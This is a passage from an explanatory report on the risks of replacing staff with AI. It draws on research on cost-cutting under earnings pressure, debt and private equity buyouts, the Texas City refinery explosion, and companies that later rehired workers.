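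But those 90 reviewers also make the pilot a less realistic test. They can take over unusual claims, notice when the AI's decisions look wrong, and explain why the rules are as they are. The pilot shows how the AI performs with experienced reviewers on hand, which may be quite different from how it will perform after they leave. The insurer would learn more if it occasionally ran the pilot without their help and had them check the results afterwards.

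A company can also keep people working alongside the AI permanently. Liu, in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty*, uses real-options theory to compare four arrangements: people only, AI only, tasks split between them, and AI that does all the work while people improve its output. Liu finds that uncertain demand delays adoption of all four and makes human input more valuable. The last arrangement is the best in the paper's examples.

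That ranking depends heavily on the assumed costs and benefits. In one of Liu's main examples, human input more than triples the profit from AI, and the total cost is still well below that of using people alone. The ranking might be different for a company with less to gain from human input. The finding that uncertainty delays adoption is more robust, because it follows from the same b/(b − 1) rule.

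### Do companies wait in practice?

Companies seem to invest less when they are uncertain. In *Measuring the Effects of Firm Uncertainty on Economic Activity*, Handley and Li (2020) measured uncertainty from the text of reports that US companies must file with the SEC. They found large effects on investment, even after controlling for industry and for shocks that vary over time.

Tewari, Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues found in *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026) that companies whose employees' work was more exposed to generative AI reduced investment after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They attribute this to the option to wait. A company that doesn't yet know what AI will cost or how well it will work has a reason to postpone spending it cannot recover.

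This is only indirect evidence about replacing staff. A company could delay investing in a new office because AI may shrink its workforce, and cut jobs at the same time. Rising interest rates and the end of technology companies' pandemic expansion could have reduced investment even if companies weren't waiting for better information about AI. Both also complicate the data on young workers.

A companion study, *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examined credit spreads on US corporate bonds from 2021 to 2024. Credit spreads are the extra interest companies pay above the government bond rate. After ChatGPT's release, spreads were nearly 0.08 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of exposure to generative AI, or about $80,000 a year on $100m of debt. A test with a false release date a year earlier found almost no effect.

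The share prices of exposed companies rose over the same period. Gandhi and colleagues explain the difference by treating generative AI as a real option to restructure a workforce, with unknown costs and chances of success. Shareholders keep most of the gains if the restructuring goes well. Lenders receive the same interest however well it goes, but can lose their money if the company fails. A wider range of possible outcomes can therefore please shareholders and worry lenders, even if both agree about what AI can do.

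Spreads widened less at companies with more institutional shareholders and at those where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that lenders trust these companies not to use the option opportunistically. This does not show that the companies make better long-term decisions about staff, because lenders mainly care whether a company can repay its debt.

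### When the option exists only on paper

A manager can defend almost any gamble by calling it an option. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004) to argue that the term applies only if the company has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a real decision to make when the time comes.

An insurer that dismisses its reviewers could fail all three. It cannot realistically return to human review if the reviewers have changed careers and nobody is training new ones. Its losses may have no clear limit if thousands of customers sue over wrongly rejected claims. And it may never consider returning, because the errors are scattered across the accounts and the manager who announced the savings does not want to look for them.

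The table of the insurer's three choices assumes that the insurer will certainly reverse its decision if the AI fails. With a reversal cost of $10m, replacing now is worth $10.6m if the insurer would reverse and −$2.0m if it never would. Replacing now beats waiting only if the chance that the insurer would reverse is at least 69%. A chief executive who has promised investors a permanently smaller workforce might find that hard to guarantee.

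Tewari recommends that companies decide beforehand which results will turn a pilot into full deployment and which will end it. The insurer could, for example, commit to restoring human review if experienced people recheck a sample of claims every month and find an error rate above a fixed limit. The checks would be more convincing if the people doing them did not report to the manager whose bonus depends on the savings.

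If the AI works, waiting three years costs the insurer $9.5m in present value, mostly in lost savings. The insurer may also lose customers to cheaper rivals. Tewari allows for this by subtracting a cost of delay from the value of waiting or piloting. If delay cost the insurer another $2m, replacing now would be better than waiting as long as reversal cost less than about $24.9m. A company can also keep running pilots for years because nobody wants to make the decision.

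*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt the value of being able to reverse the decision. It compares the cost of a person and an AI system for each task, including an allowance for the risk of errors, legal trouble and reputational damage. If the AI becomes cheaper than the person and its cost never rises again, while human costs stay the same, the company never returns the task to that person.

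The result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Banerjee and Singh also assume that switching costs are negligible, which removes the problem that makes irreversible decisions risky. They write in their discussion that the irreversibility "is not absolute", but later summarise the change as "directional and irreversible". The insurer's bad case does not meet their conditions, because the full cost of the AI rises from $6m to $18m a year once the delayed losses begin.

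Still, if AI keeps improving, failures may be temporary, which makes being able to return to human reviewers much less valuable. Suppose the insurer's AI fails in year 4, but a new version removes the whole loss from year 6 onward. If the insurer knew this at the end of year 3 and returning would cost more than about $0.6m, it would do better to keep the AI and accept two bad years. Replacing the reviewers at the start would also be better than waiting, whatever the reversal cost.

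A company that expects every failure to be brief therefore has little reason to spend money on keeping the decision reversible. But it has to decide before it knows what will go wrong, and better software may not replace everything experienced staff knew. The insurer would also need people who could tell whether the new version had fixed the problem.

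## What happens to safety, quality and compliance under earnings pressure?

An insurer needs people to test its AI, recheck its decisions and make sure it complies with the law, but these people bring in no revenue. Their jobs, like those of maintenance crews, safety trainers and product testers, are easy to cut because the savings are immediate and in most years nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the insurer has a compliance team that costs $1m a year and looks for claims the company has rejected illegally. The team reduces the chance of a $100m penalty from 3% a year to 1%, which saves the insurer an average of $2m a year, twice what the team costs. But an insurer that dismisses the team still has a 91% chance of avoiding a penalty for the next three years, compared with 97% if it keeps the team. The manager who makes the cut will probably never see the harm, and may take three penalty-free years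 as proof that the company didn't need the team.

When harm occurs, it is hard to trace to a particular cut. Accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that injuries can make workers harder to recruit or lead them to demand higher pay, but only after a delay. Investors can't easily see the cut itself either. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) points out that companies generally don't track how much they spend on safety.

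### Injuries at companies that just reach the forecast

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether companies neglect safety to reach profit forecasts. It matches injury records that US workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, with the accounts of the companies that owned those workplaces. The data cover 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces.

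Caskey and Ozel focused on companies that met analysts' forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had found such companies manage their earnings more often. At the median workplace of these companies, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury in a year, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After accounting for other differences between companies, they found a gap in injury rates of between 5% and 15%, and put it at roughly 12%.

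The companies that missed the forecast did not have the most injuries. This is evidence against the explanation that troubled companies have both weak profits and dangerous workplaces, whether or not their managers cut safety to reach a target. The comparison may even understate the effect, since a company that cut safety and still missed the forecast is counted in the comparison group. The relationship is still a correlation, however. An unexpectedly busy period could bring in just enough profit to reach the forecast and also exhaust the staff.

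Workload seems to matter. At companies that just reached the forecast, 10% more production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. There were also more injuries where these companies had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision but also many other expenses.

The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel think these conditions make injuries harder for managers to overlook. The same conditions also make the company bear more of the cost of injuries, so this finding is consistent with an externality as well as with short-termism. But an externality alone would not explain why injuries are higher at companies that only just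 reach the forecast.

The analysts who forecast earnings can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers discussed safety more often when presenting results. Attention from headquarters may likewise help or harm compliance. UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that workplaces easy to reach from headquarters usually had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts.

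### Pollution and unpaid wages

Researchers have found the same pattern in pollution. US companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals when they met or just beat the earnings forecast, UCLA Anderson Review reports. The researchers compared each of 559 companies with itself in other years between 1994 and 2018, so lasting differences between clean and dirty companies cannot explain the result. Releases did not rise in the same way when companies beat the forecast comfortably or missed it badly, which suggests that pollution does not simply follow profit.

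A factory can quickly cut spending on pollution control, for example by switching off a scrubber, which removes harmful gases from its exhaust, and switching it on again later. Managers seem to have considered the risk of getting caught. Only air pollution increased, and it is harder to trace than waste in water or on land. Releases of lead and ozone, which US regulators monitor in real time, did not rise significantly. Companies with better environmental ratings increased their pollution more, possibly because their good record had earned them some tolerance from regulators and the public.

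Most of the harm from this pollution falls on people outside the companies responsible, but profit forecasts still affect when they pollute. A patient owner might prevent the increases that occur when profits are close to the forecast but still pollute too much every year.

Pressure may also lead companies to break employment law. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Raghunandan found that companies that barely met earnings forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft. This includes refusing overtime pay and making staff under-report their hours.

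### Companies that are short of money

A company can also neglect safety because it can't afford to spend more on it. Cohn and Wardlaw studied injuries at 2,251 US companies from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day.

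Indebted companies may simply do more dangerous work, so Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes in its industry and state. Injuries increased with earlier debt but were unrelated to later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing. Even so, they do not treat this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because something else, such as worsening management, could increase both.

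They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When lending froze in the financial crisis, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due struggled to replace it.
- As oil prices moved, oil producers had more or less cash to spend on their other businesses.

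Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, about 15% of a company's assets, changes the injury rate by 8% to 12%. The oil test covers only 19 oil companies, and in the crisis test the two groups of workplaces had different injury trends before the crisis. However, to explain these results, a hidden cause would have to distort three largely unrelated tests in the same direction.

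Product quality suffers too. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Badly run companies might have both large debts and faulty products, so Kini and colleagues used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis.

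A shortage of money is a different problem from short-termism. A manager who plans decades ahead may still postpone safety work if the company cannot borrow to pay for it, and tying that manager's pay to long-term results would not help. Safety can also worsen when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines increased when metal prices rose. When prices are high, a mine gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on safety instead of production. Shocks that only gave the mines more cash reduced injuries.

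Neglecting safety is expensive for shareholders too. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, much of it probably in the higher wages that people demand for dangerous work. They warn that this figure depends on many assumptions.

### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a processing unit left a drain valve closed for more than three hours while liquid flowed into a tower. The tower overfilled, and so did an emergency drum that vented straight into the air. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid escaped in under two minutes, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, which BP had allowed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

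The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that cost-cutting in the 1990s, first by the previous owner, Amoco, and then by BP, had left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. Shortly after the two companies merged in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries. The refinery then reduced the number of control board operators in the area from two to one. In 2003, it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run.

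The refinery also cut training, and cost pressures kept it from using simulators to prepare operators for emergencies. Cost was one reason managers did not replace the drum with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. The investigators believed a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

More than five years passed between the 1999 cut and the explosion, and BP had clear warnings in the last three of them.

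| Year | Warnings and decisions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | A new refinery manager finds the equipment "in complete decline". An internal report blames a decade of lower maintenance spending. |
| 2003 | A BP hazard review recommends a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery does not add one. |
| 2004 | A fire costs $30m, and two other accidents kill three people. BP executives challenge refineries to cut budgets by another 25% for 2005. |
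| Plan for 2005 | The refinery lists as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". |

BP did respond to these warnings. Maintenance spending rose in 2004, but largely to meet environmental rules and deal with accidents and breakdowns that had already happened. According to the investigators, executives relied too much on injury statistics and worked mainly on preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Injury statistics are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Merritt (2007), who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, told Congress that the refinery had a "checkbook mentality", meaning it spent only the money on hand instead of setting a budget large enough to deal with the risks.

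The investigators also found problems that they did not blame on budgets. Staff had calibrated the tower's liquid-level gauge using a data sheet that was probably 30 years out of date. The gauge showed less than nine feet of liquid and falling, while the real level was rising to 158 feet. Operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and BP had no rules for shift handovers. A legally required study of the safety valves was 13 years overdue, so the failure to do it began under Amoco.

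BP denied that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman said the company's own investigation had not named the cuts as a root cause, EHS Today's *CSB* reported. One accident cannot show what would have happened with a bigger budget, and some of these failures would have been cheap to fix. But after three serious incidents at a Scottish refinery in 2000, BP officials had written that "there was too much emphasis on short term cost reduction". That supports short-termism as part of the explanation, although the investigators described pressure from internal cost targets rather than analysts' forecasts.

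### Giving the checks to AI

None of this research tested AI, and both injury studies left out financial companies such as insurers. Automation also differs from these cuts because a company that replaces its checkers with AI may get more checking for less money, while one that cuts its maintenance budget usually gets less maintenance.

The Texas City accident provides some support for automation. The investigators called written procedures the least reliable safeguard against such accidents and noted that modern control systems can shut off the flow automatically. The refinery could also have set its control panel to calculate how much liquid was in the tower, but had not. Software also does not get tired after 29 shifts. In insurance, an AI system could examine every claim, while a human team might have time for only a small sample.

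However, automatic checks depend on instruments and records that people must maintain. A shut-off that relied on the faulty level reading would have allowed the tower to fill. The refinery's maintenance software let staff close a work order without making the repair, and supervisors signed off equipment checks that nobody had done. An AI system that read only those records could have rated the equipment as being in good condition.

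Some technology companies have already given such work to AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had staff review new features for risks such as harm to privacy or children. In May 2025, the US broadcaster NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used people for new and complex ones. In October, Meta cut jobs in its risk department and told staff that automation had replaced much of the manual review.

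In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of UK jobs, many in content moderation, as it made more use of AI. It also planned to move some of the work to other offices and outside contractors.

Public evidence does not show whether users became less safe at either company. TikTok said automated systems already handled more than 85% of its removals of rule-breaking content, but that figure does not measure how much harmful content the systems missed. At Meta, a poor review might lead to a lawsuit or a fine only years later. Meta was also highly profitable in 2025, so it may have acted more because it wanted to release products faster than because it feared missing a forecast.

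The insurer would have the same difficulty judging the results. Suppose it replaces its $1m compliance team with an AI system that costs $200,000 a year. The change is worthwhile if it raises the yearly chance of a $100m penalty by less than 0.8 percentage points. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would therefore justify the switch, but a rise to 2.5% would not. The chance of three years without a penalty is 96% in the first case and 93% in the second, so managers could learn almost nothing from the absence of a penalty about whether they were right to switch. If the AI instead lowers the chance of a penalty, the insurer benefits from both lower costs and lower risk, but managers would find that just as hard to see.

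Smaller failures can give an earlier warning. The drum at Texas City had released flammable vapour in eight known incidents before the explosion, and the refinery had investigated only three. The insurer could ask experienced people to recheck a random sample of rejected claims, though they may stop looking carefully if they rarely find an error.

If AI halves the cost of checking a claim, an insurer can either check twice as many claims for the same money or report a higher profit. A company that is about to miss its forecast has a reason to choose the higher profit. Caskey and Ozel's findings suggest that this temptation is weaker where a poor record soon costs the company money.

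After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA require companies to review the safety effects of reorganisations, staff changes and budget cuts. BP's executives had cut spending without doing this. An insurer could do a similar review before replacing its compliance team with AI. It could run the AI on a year of old cases and count the violations that the team caught but the AI missed.

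## What do private equity buyouts show about aggressive cost-cutting?

In a private equity buyout, an investment fund buys a company, mostly with borrowed money, and plans to sell it within several years. The fund controls the board and can replace the managers, so it can cut costs faster than most owners. It has no quarterly forecast to meet, but it does want to sell by a certain date. Buyouts therefore help show whether owners give up long-term value when they have the power to cut costs and know they will sell.

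### Debt, pay and the planned sale

Most private equity funds have to return their investors' money within ten years, so they usually keep a company for three to seven years (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*). The fund's managers earn most of their pay from a 20% share of the profit. The company, rather than the fund, owes the money borrowed to buy it.

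Suppose a fund buys a company for $100m, using $25m of its own money and $75m of debt. Leaving interest aside, if the company's value rises to $120m, the fund's stake grows from $25m to $45m and its managers receive a $4m profit share. If the value falls to $60m, the fund loses its $25m and the lenders lose $15m. The managers get no profit share, but they lose only whatever money they invested themselves. Debt and the profit share therefore encourage even managers who think far ahead to take risks.

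A fund that plans to sell a company still has reason to protect its future profits, because the next owner should pay less if the fund has damaged them. If a fund buys the insurer, replaces its claims reviewers with AI and sells after three years, its gain depends on the profits the buyer expects from year 4 to year 10.

| Buyer's yearly forecast, compared with keeping the reviewers | Change in the sale price | Fund's total gain, present value at 8% |
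|---|---|---|
| $2m worse off (correct) | −$10.4m | −$2.0m |
| No difference | 0 | +$6.3m |
| $4m better off, as in years 1 to 3 | +$20.8m | +$22.8m |

If the buyer is well informed, the fund would keep the reviewers, because it would lose $2.0m by cutting them, the same as an owner who stays for ten years. But if the buyer expects the savings to last, the fund gains far more by cutting them than the $6.3m that tempts a manager with a three-year horizon. The fund would keep the reviewers only if it thought the buyer would foresee a loss of more than about $1.5m a year.

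Buyers hire accountants and lawyers to investigate a company before they pay, and they can usually ask for more information than ordinary shareholders get. But the insurer's accounts contain no figure for lost expertise, and the buyer may have no evidence beyond three good years.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2017 to study about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the US. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of them. The main analysis covers 4.2 million patients on short stays, usually to recover after a hospital procedure. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid most of the bill. About one in six patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

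The researchers compared homes before and after a buyout, allowing for changes at other homes in the region, and found that the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average. However, the homes had also started to take healthier patients, which could hide a decline in care.

To get around this, the researchers compared patients who lived relatively close to a fund-owned home with those who lived farther away, because people tend to choose a nearby home. The two groups were very similar in age, sex and health. Living five miles closer raised the chance of going to a fund-owned home by 2.6 percentage points. If such a home increased a patient's risk of dying by 2 percentage points, the death rate among people living five miles closer would be about 0.05 points higher (2.6% of 2 points).

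The researchers used differences of this kind to estimate that going to a fund-owned home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over 12 years. The estimate is imprecise. A related calculation for the average patient in the sample gives an increase of 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.0, so the true figure could plausibly be below 1 or above 4. Some patients seem to have done no worse than they would have elsewhere.

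The cuts in staffing were small. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who give most of the everyday care, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient, while the more highly trained registered nurses worked about 10% more. Total spending on nurses fell by 2% to 2.5%. Using earlier research on staffing, Gupta and colleagues calculate that the loss of front-line hours would raise the death rate by 0.25 percentage points, only an eighth of the estimated effect of buyouts. Other changes may explain some of the rest. After buyouts, homes did worse on care standards such as disinfecting surfaces and storing drugs properly. They also kept some patients longer, and Medicare pays the full cost of the first 20 days.

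Death rates rose by about 14% among healthier patients and about 8% among the sickest, relative to each group's usual rate. This is probably because the sickest patients depend on registered nurses, while healthier ones mainly need help getting to the toilet or avoiding infection. An insurer that keeps its best reviewers for the hardest claims could make a similar mistake with claims that look routine.

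While spending on nurses fell, interest payments rose by 224% and rent on buildings by 77%. The Carlyle Group, a large private equity firm, bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, using borrowed money for roughly three-quarters of the price. Four years later it sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them from the new owner. HCR ManorCare could not pay its rent and interest, and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

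The study offers only weak evidence that short-termism explains the harm. If an approaching sale were the cause, quality should fall more when the fund buying the home is older and has less time before it must sell. Gupta and colleagues found a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. The test is limited because even a new fund plans to sell sooner than most other owners.

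Admissions rose by 3.3% despite the worse care, and Medicare's daily rates did not depend on the quality of care. If bad care does little to reduce a home's profits even in the long run, the harm is mostly an externality, and an owner who cared only about long-term profit would have much the same reason to cut costs.

Findings on nursing homes are mixed. *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes* found that, among long-stay residents, emergency visits that good care might have prevented rose by 13.1% in private equity-owned homes relative to other for-profit homes, before adjusting for differences between residents. Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier study of five chains in Ohio, by Huang and Bowblis, that found little evidence of a decline in quality for long-stay residents.

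### Infections, falls and emergency care

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 US hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 259 similar hospitals, from up to three years before each purchase to three years after. They counted infections, falls and other harm to patients that hospital staff can usually prevent.

Among Medicare patients at the acquired hospitals, such harm rose by 25.4% relative to the other hospitals. Infections from central lines, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein, rose by 37.7%, even though the acquired hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. These events are rare, so the overall increase was 4.6 more cases per 10,000 stays. Patients were no more likely to have died by 30 days after leaving. But the acquired hospitals had also begun to admit slightly younger patients and fewer poor ones.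 That mix of patients would normally suffer less harm, so the figures may understate the decline in care.

Kannan and other researchers later examined emergency departments and intensive care units at 49 fund-owned hospitals and 293 others, HealthDay (2025) reported. Salary spending in these departments fell 16% to 18% after the buyouts, and deaths of Medicare patients in emergency departments rose 13.4%, according to Medical Economics. Song, who also worked on the earlier study, told Harvard Medical School that cutting staff in such departments often reduces their capacity to care for people.

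Deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The acquired hospitals were also sending more of their sickest patients to other hospitals, so some deaths may have occurred there.

Researchers at BIDMC, a Boston hospital, found that patients' experience of care at hospitals owned by private equity firms worsened each year after the purchase, compared with other hospitals (*Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals*, 2025). An owner who checked the results after one year would have seen only part of the decline.

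But buyouts do not harm every kind of health care. Dixit, Philips and colleagues found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after funds bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits (*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, 2026).

### Where buyouts do better

Outside health care, private equity has a better record. In *Private Equity and Employment*, Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues followed 3,200 US companies that funds bought between 1980 and 2005, and their 150,000 workplaces. Employment at these workplaces fell by 3% over two years and 6% over five, relative to similar workplaces. The losses came mainly from buyouts of listed companies and from particular sectors, including services.

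Many of these companies also opened new workplaces. *Private Equity, Jobs, and Productivity* (2014), by the same researchers, found that the net loss of jobs was only about 1% over two years when those workplaces were counted. Productivity rose, mainly because the companies closed less productive workplaces sooner and opened more productive ones. Earnings per worker fell. Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) later found that the effects on jobs and productivity vary widely with the type of buyout, the fund and the state of the economy, so an average is a poor guide to any one deal.

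These productivity gains are also a poor guide to the effects of replacing staff with AI. A company that closes its worst factory keeps the know-how in its best one, but an insurer that replaces its whole claims department may have no other staff who know the work.

Other studies found benefits for customers or workers. Bernstein and Sheen studied health inspections of restaurant chains in Florida and found that restaurants became cleaner and safer after buyouts. Restaurants run by the chains themselves improved more than those run by independent franchisees, which suggests that the new owners caused the improvement. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after buyouts of listed companies, although Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier linked higher debt to more injuries. Freedom from quarterly forecasts or better management might explain the fall in injuries.

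In the third study, Agrawal and Tambe found that workers at companies bought by private equity gained technology skills that helped them later in their careers. This is encouraging for employees who work with AI after a buyout, but less so for those AI replaces, because they never get to use it.

### Can customers tell, and who pays?

Gupta and colleagues suggest why the results differ. A private equity fund pursues profit harder than most owners. It has to please customers who can judge quality and pay for it themselves, but it can earn more by cutting care when customers cannot judge quality and someone else pays.

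Comparisons within one industry offer the best support, because restaurants and hospitals differ in too many ways. In nursing homes, the fall in official quality ratings came entirely from homes that got a higher than average share of their revenue from Medicare. Gupta and colleagues also cite a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, in which private equity improved the availability of nurses in competitive markets but reduced it where a few homes dominated.

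At for-profit colleges, too, students struggle to judge quality in advance and the government pays much of the bill. Eaton, Howell and Yannelis found that after private equity funds bought such colleges, graduation rates fell and profits rose.

Some of the evidence fits this pattern less well. Diners cannot see into a restaurant's kitchen, but hygiene improved after buyouts. Nursing homes have public star ratings, yet earlier research found that patients respond to them weakly or not at all. Medicare pays hospitals less if too many patients suffer preventable harm, but such harm still increased after buyouts. Medicare also pays for much primary care, but Dixit and colleagues found no comparable damage there.

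A modified explanation would cover most of these cases: owners protect quality when a decline would soon cost them a lot of money because customers leave, inspectors step in or staff demand higher pay. A health inspector can close a restaurant, while a small cut in Medicare payments may cost a hospital less than the extra nurses would. Patients can also leave a family doctor more easily than they can leave an intensive care unit. This explanation is partly a guess made after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it across industries.

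### What this would mean for AI

None of these studies examined AI, but if the explanation is right, replacing staff with AI should do more harm in some kinds of work than in others.

A cost-cutting owner of an insurer would probably correct overpaid claims much faster than wrongful rejections that customers never challenge, because overpayments cost the insurer money. Large business customers have more protection than households because their brokers see many claims and can move their clients to another insurer.

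Care homes for older people carry the greatest risk. A home might cut its night staff because an AI system monitors residents for falls, and a resident with dementia could hardly compare the new arrangement with the old one. AI could also improve care if the home used it to write up notes and let carers spend the time saved with residents.

Companies pay for their own audits, but investors rely on the results, and a missed fraud may stay hidden for years. An audit firm that replaces junior staff with AI could therefore lower its standards without losing clients. Regulators inspect a sample of audits, and the evidence from restaurants suggests that inspections can help if a bad inspection harms the firm enough.

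Customer service should be safer, since customers who can't get an answer notice immediately and can switch to a competitor. That protection is weaker when they have a two-year contract. A company may also be happy with a chatbot that makes refunds hard to get.

### Buyout funds and AI companies join forces

In May 2026, the two best-known AI laboratories turned to private equity to find customers. OpenAI raised more than $4 billion from investors including TPG, Brookfield, Advent and Bain Capital for a new firm, The Deployment Company, which helps businesses use its software. The partners own or serve more than 2,000 companies, according to a source quoted by Fiegerman and Singh in *OpenAI finalises $10 billion joint venture with PE firms to deploy AI*.

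Within minutes of that news, Anthropic announced a similar firm with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in around $300m, and Goldman Sachs $150m, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). The firm launched in July as Ode, according to *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026).

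Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the goal as bringing its AI system, Claude, into the "most important operations" of mid-sized companies. Patrick Healy, the head of Hellman & Friedman, said in a Business Wire press release that "the near-term value to our portfolio companies is substantial". PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) reports that funds have also begun to place AI experts inside companies they own to help those businesses grow. Companies can pursue all these aims without dismissing anyone, so the statements do not show how many jobs the funds plan to replace.

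The ventures also create a conflict of interest. A fund that invests in Ode profits when Ode wins customers, and the fund can influence whether the companies it owns become customers. The Daily Upside's *Anthropic, OpenAI Team with Private Equity to Rev Up AI Adoption* calls these companies a "captive audience". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had guaranteed its private equity investors a return of 17.5% a year, but Reuters could not confirm this. If the report is right, those investors would receive the return whether or not the software helped their companies. But a fund usually has much more money in the companies it owns than in a venture like this, so it would be foolish to damage them for a few contracts.

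The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that Ode wants clients to pay it for results, and that these ventures are still working out how to charge and how to hire enough engineers. Whether such contracts protect clients depends on how they define a result. If a supplier received a tenth of the insurer's yearly saving for three years, it would collect $400,000 a year and bear none of the losses that start in year 4. The insurer could instead hold back part of the fee until experienced people had rechecked a sample of later claims.

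Some investors go further and buy service firms to automate them. General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, has backed companies that buy customer support and IT support businesses and use AI to do part of the work. Thrive Holdings, which the venture capital firm Thrive Capital set up in 2025, buys accounting and IT service firms for the same purpose, but says it intends to keep them long term. If it does, comparing its firms with firms owned by funds that plan to sell could help separate the effect of planning to sell from the effect of aggressive cost-cutting.

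There is no good independent evidence yet on how any of these plans affect the quality of work, staff expertise or long-run profits. A fund that buys a company in 2026 will typically sell it between 2029 and 2033, so the next owner may be the first to discover any damage.

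## What happened at firms that replaced staff with AI?

By late 2026, several companies that had replaced staff with AI had brought people back, a trend the press calls the "AI boomerang". It is hard to know how common this is, according to an Associated Press article on Boston 25 News, partly because companies don't always announce a change of mind.

### Companies that brought people back

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the quickest and clearest reversal. In July 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. A union said calls were increasing and the bank was asking staff to work overtime. The bank reversed the cuts on 21 August. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* quotes the bank's admission that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant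 business considerations".

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was weak support for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, that is about nine calls each per working day, and call centre staff can usually answer many more. The reversal probably cost little because it came within weeks.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known example. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said a chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Klarna's workforce shrank from 5,500 to 3,400, mostly because the company stopped replacing people who left. In 2025, a little over a year after launching the chatbot, Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, and that quality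 had suffered.

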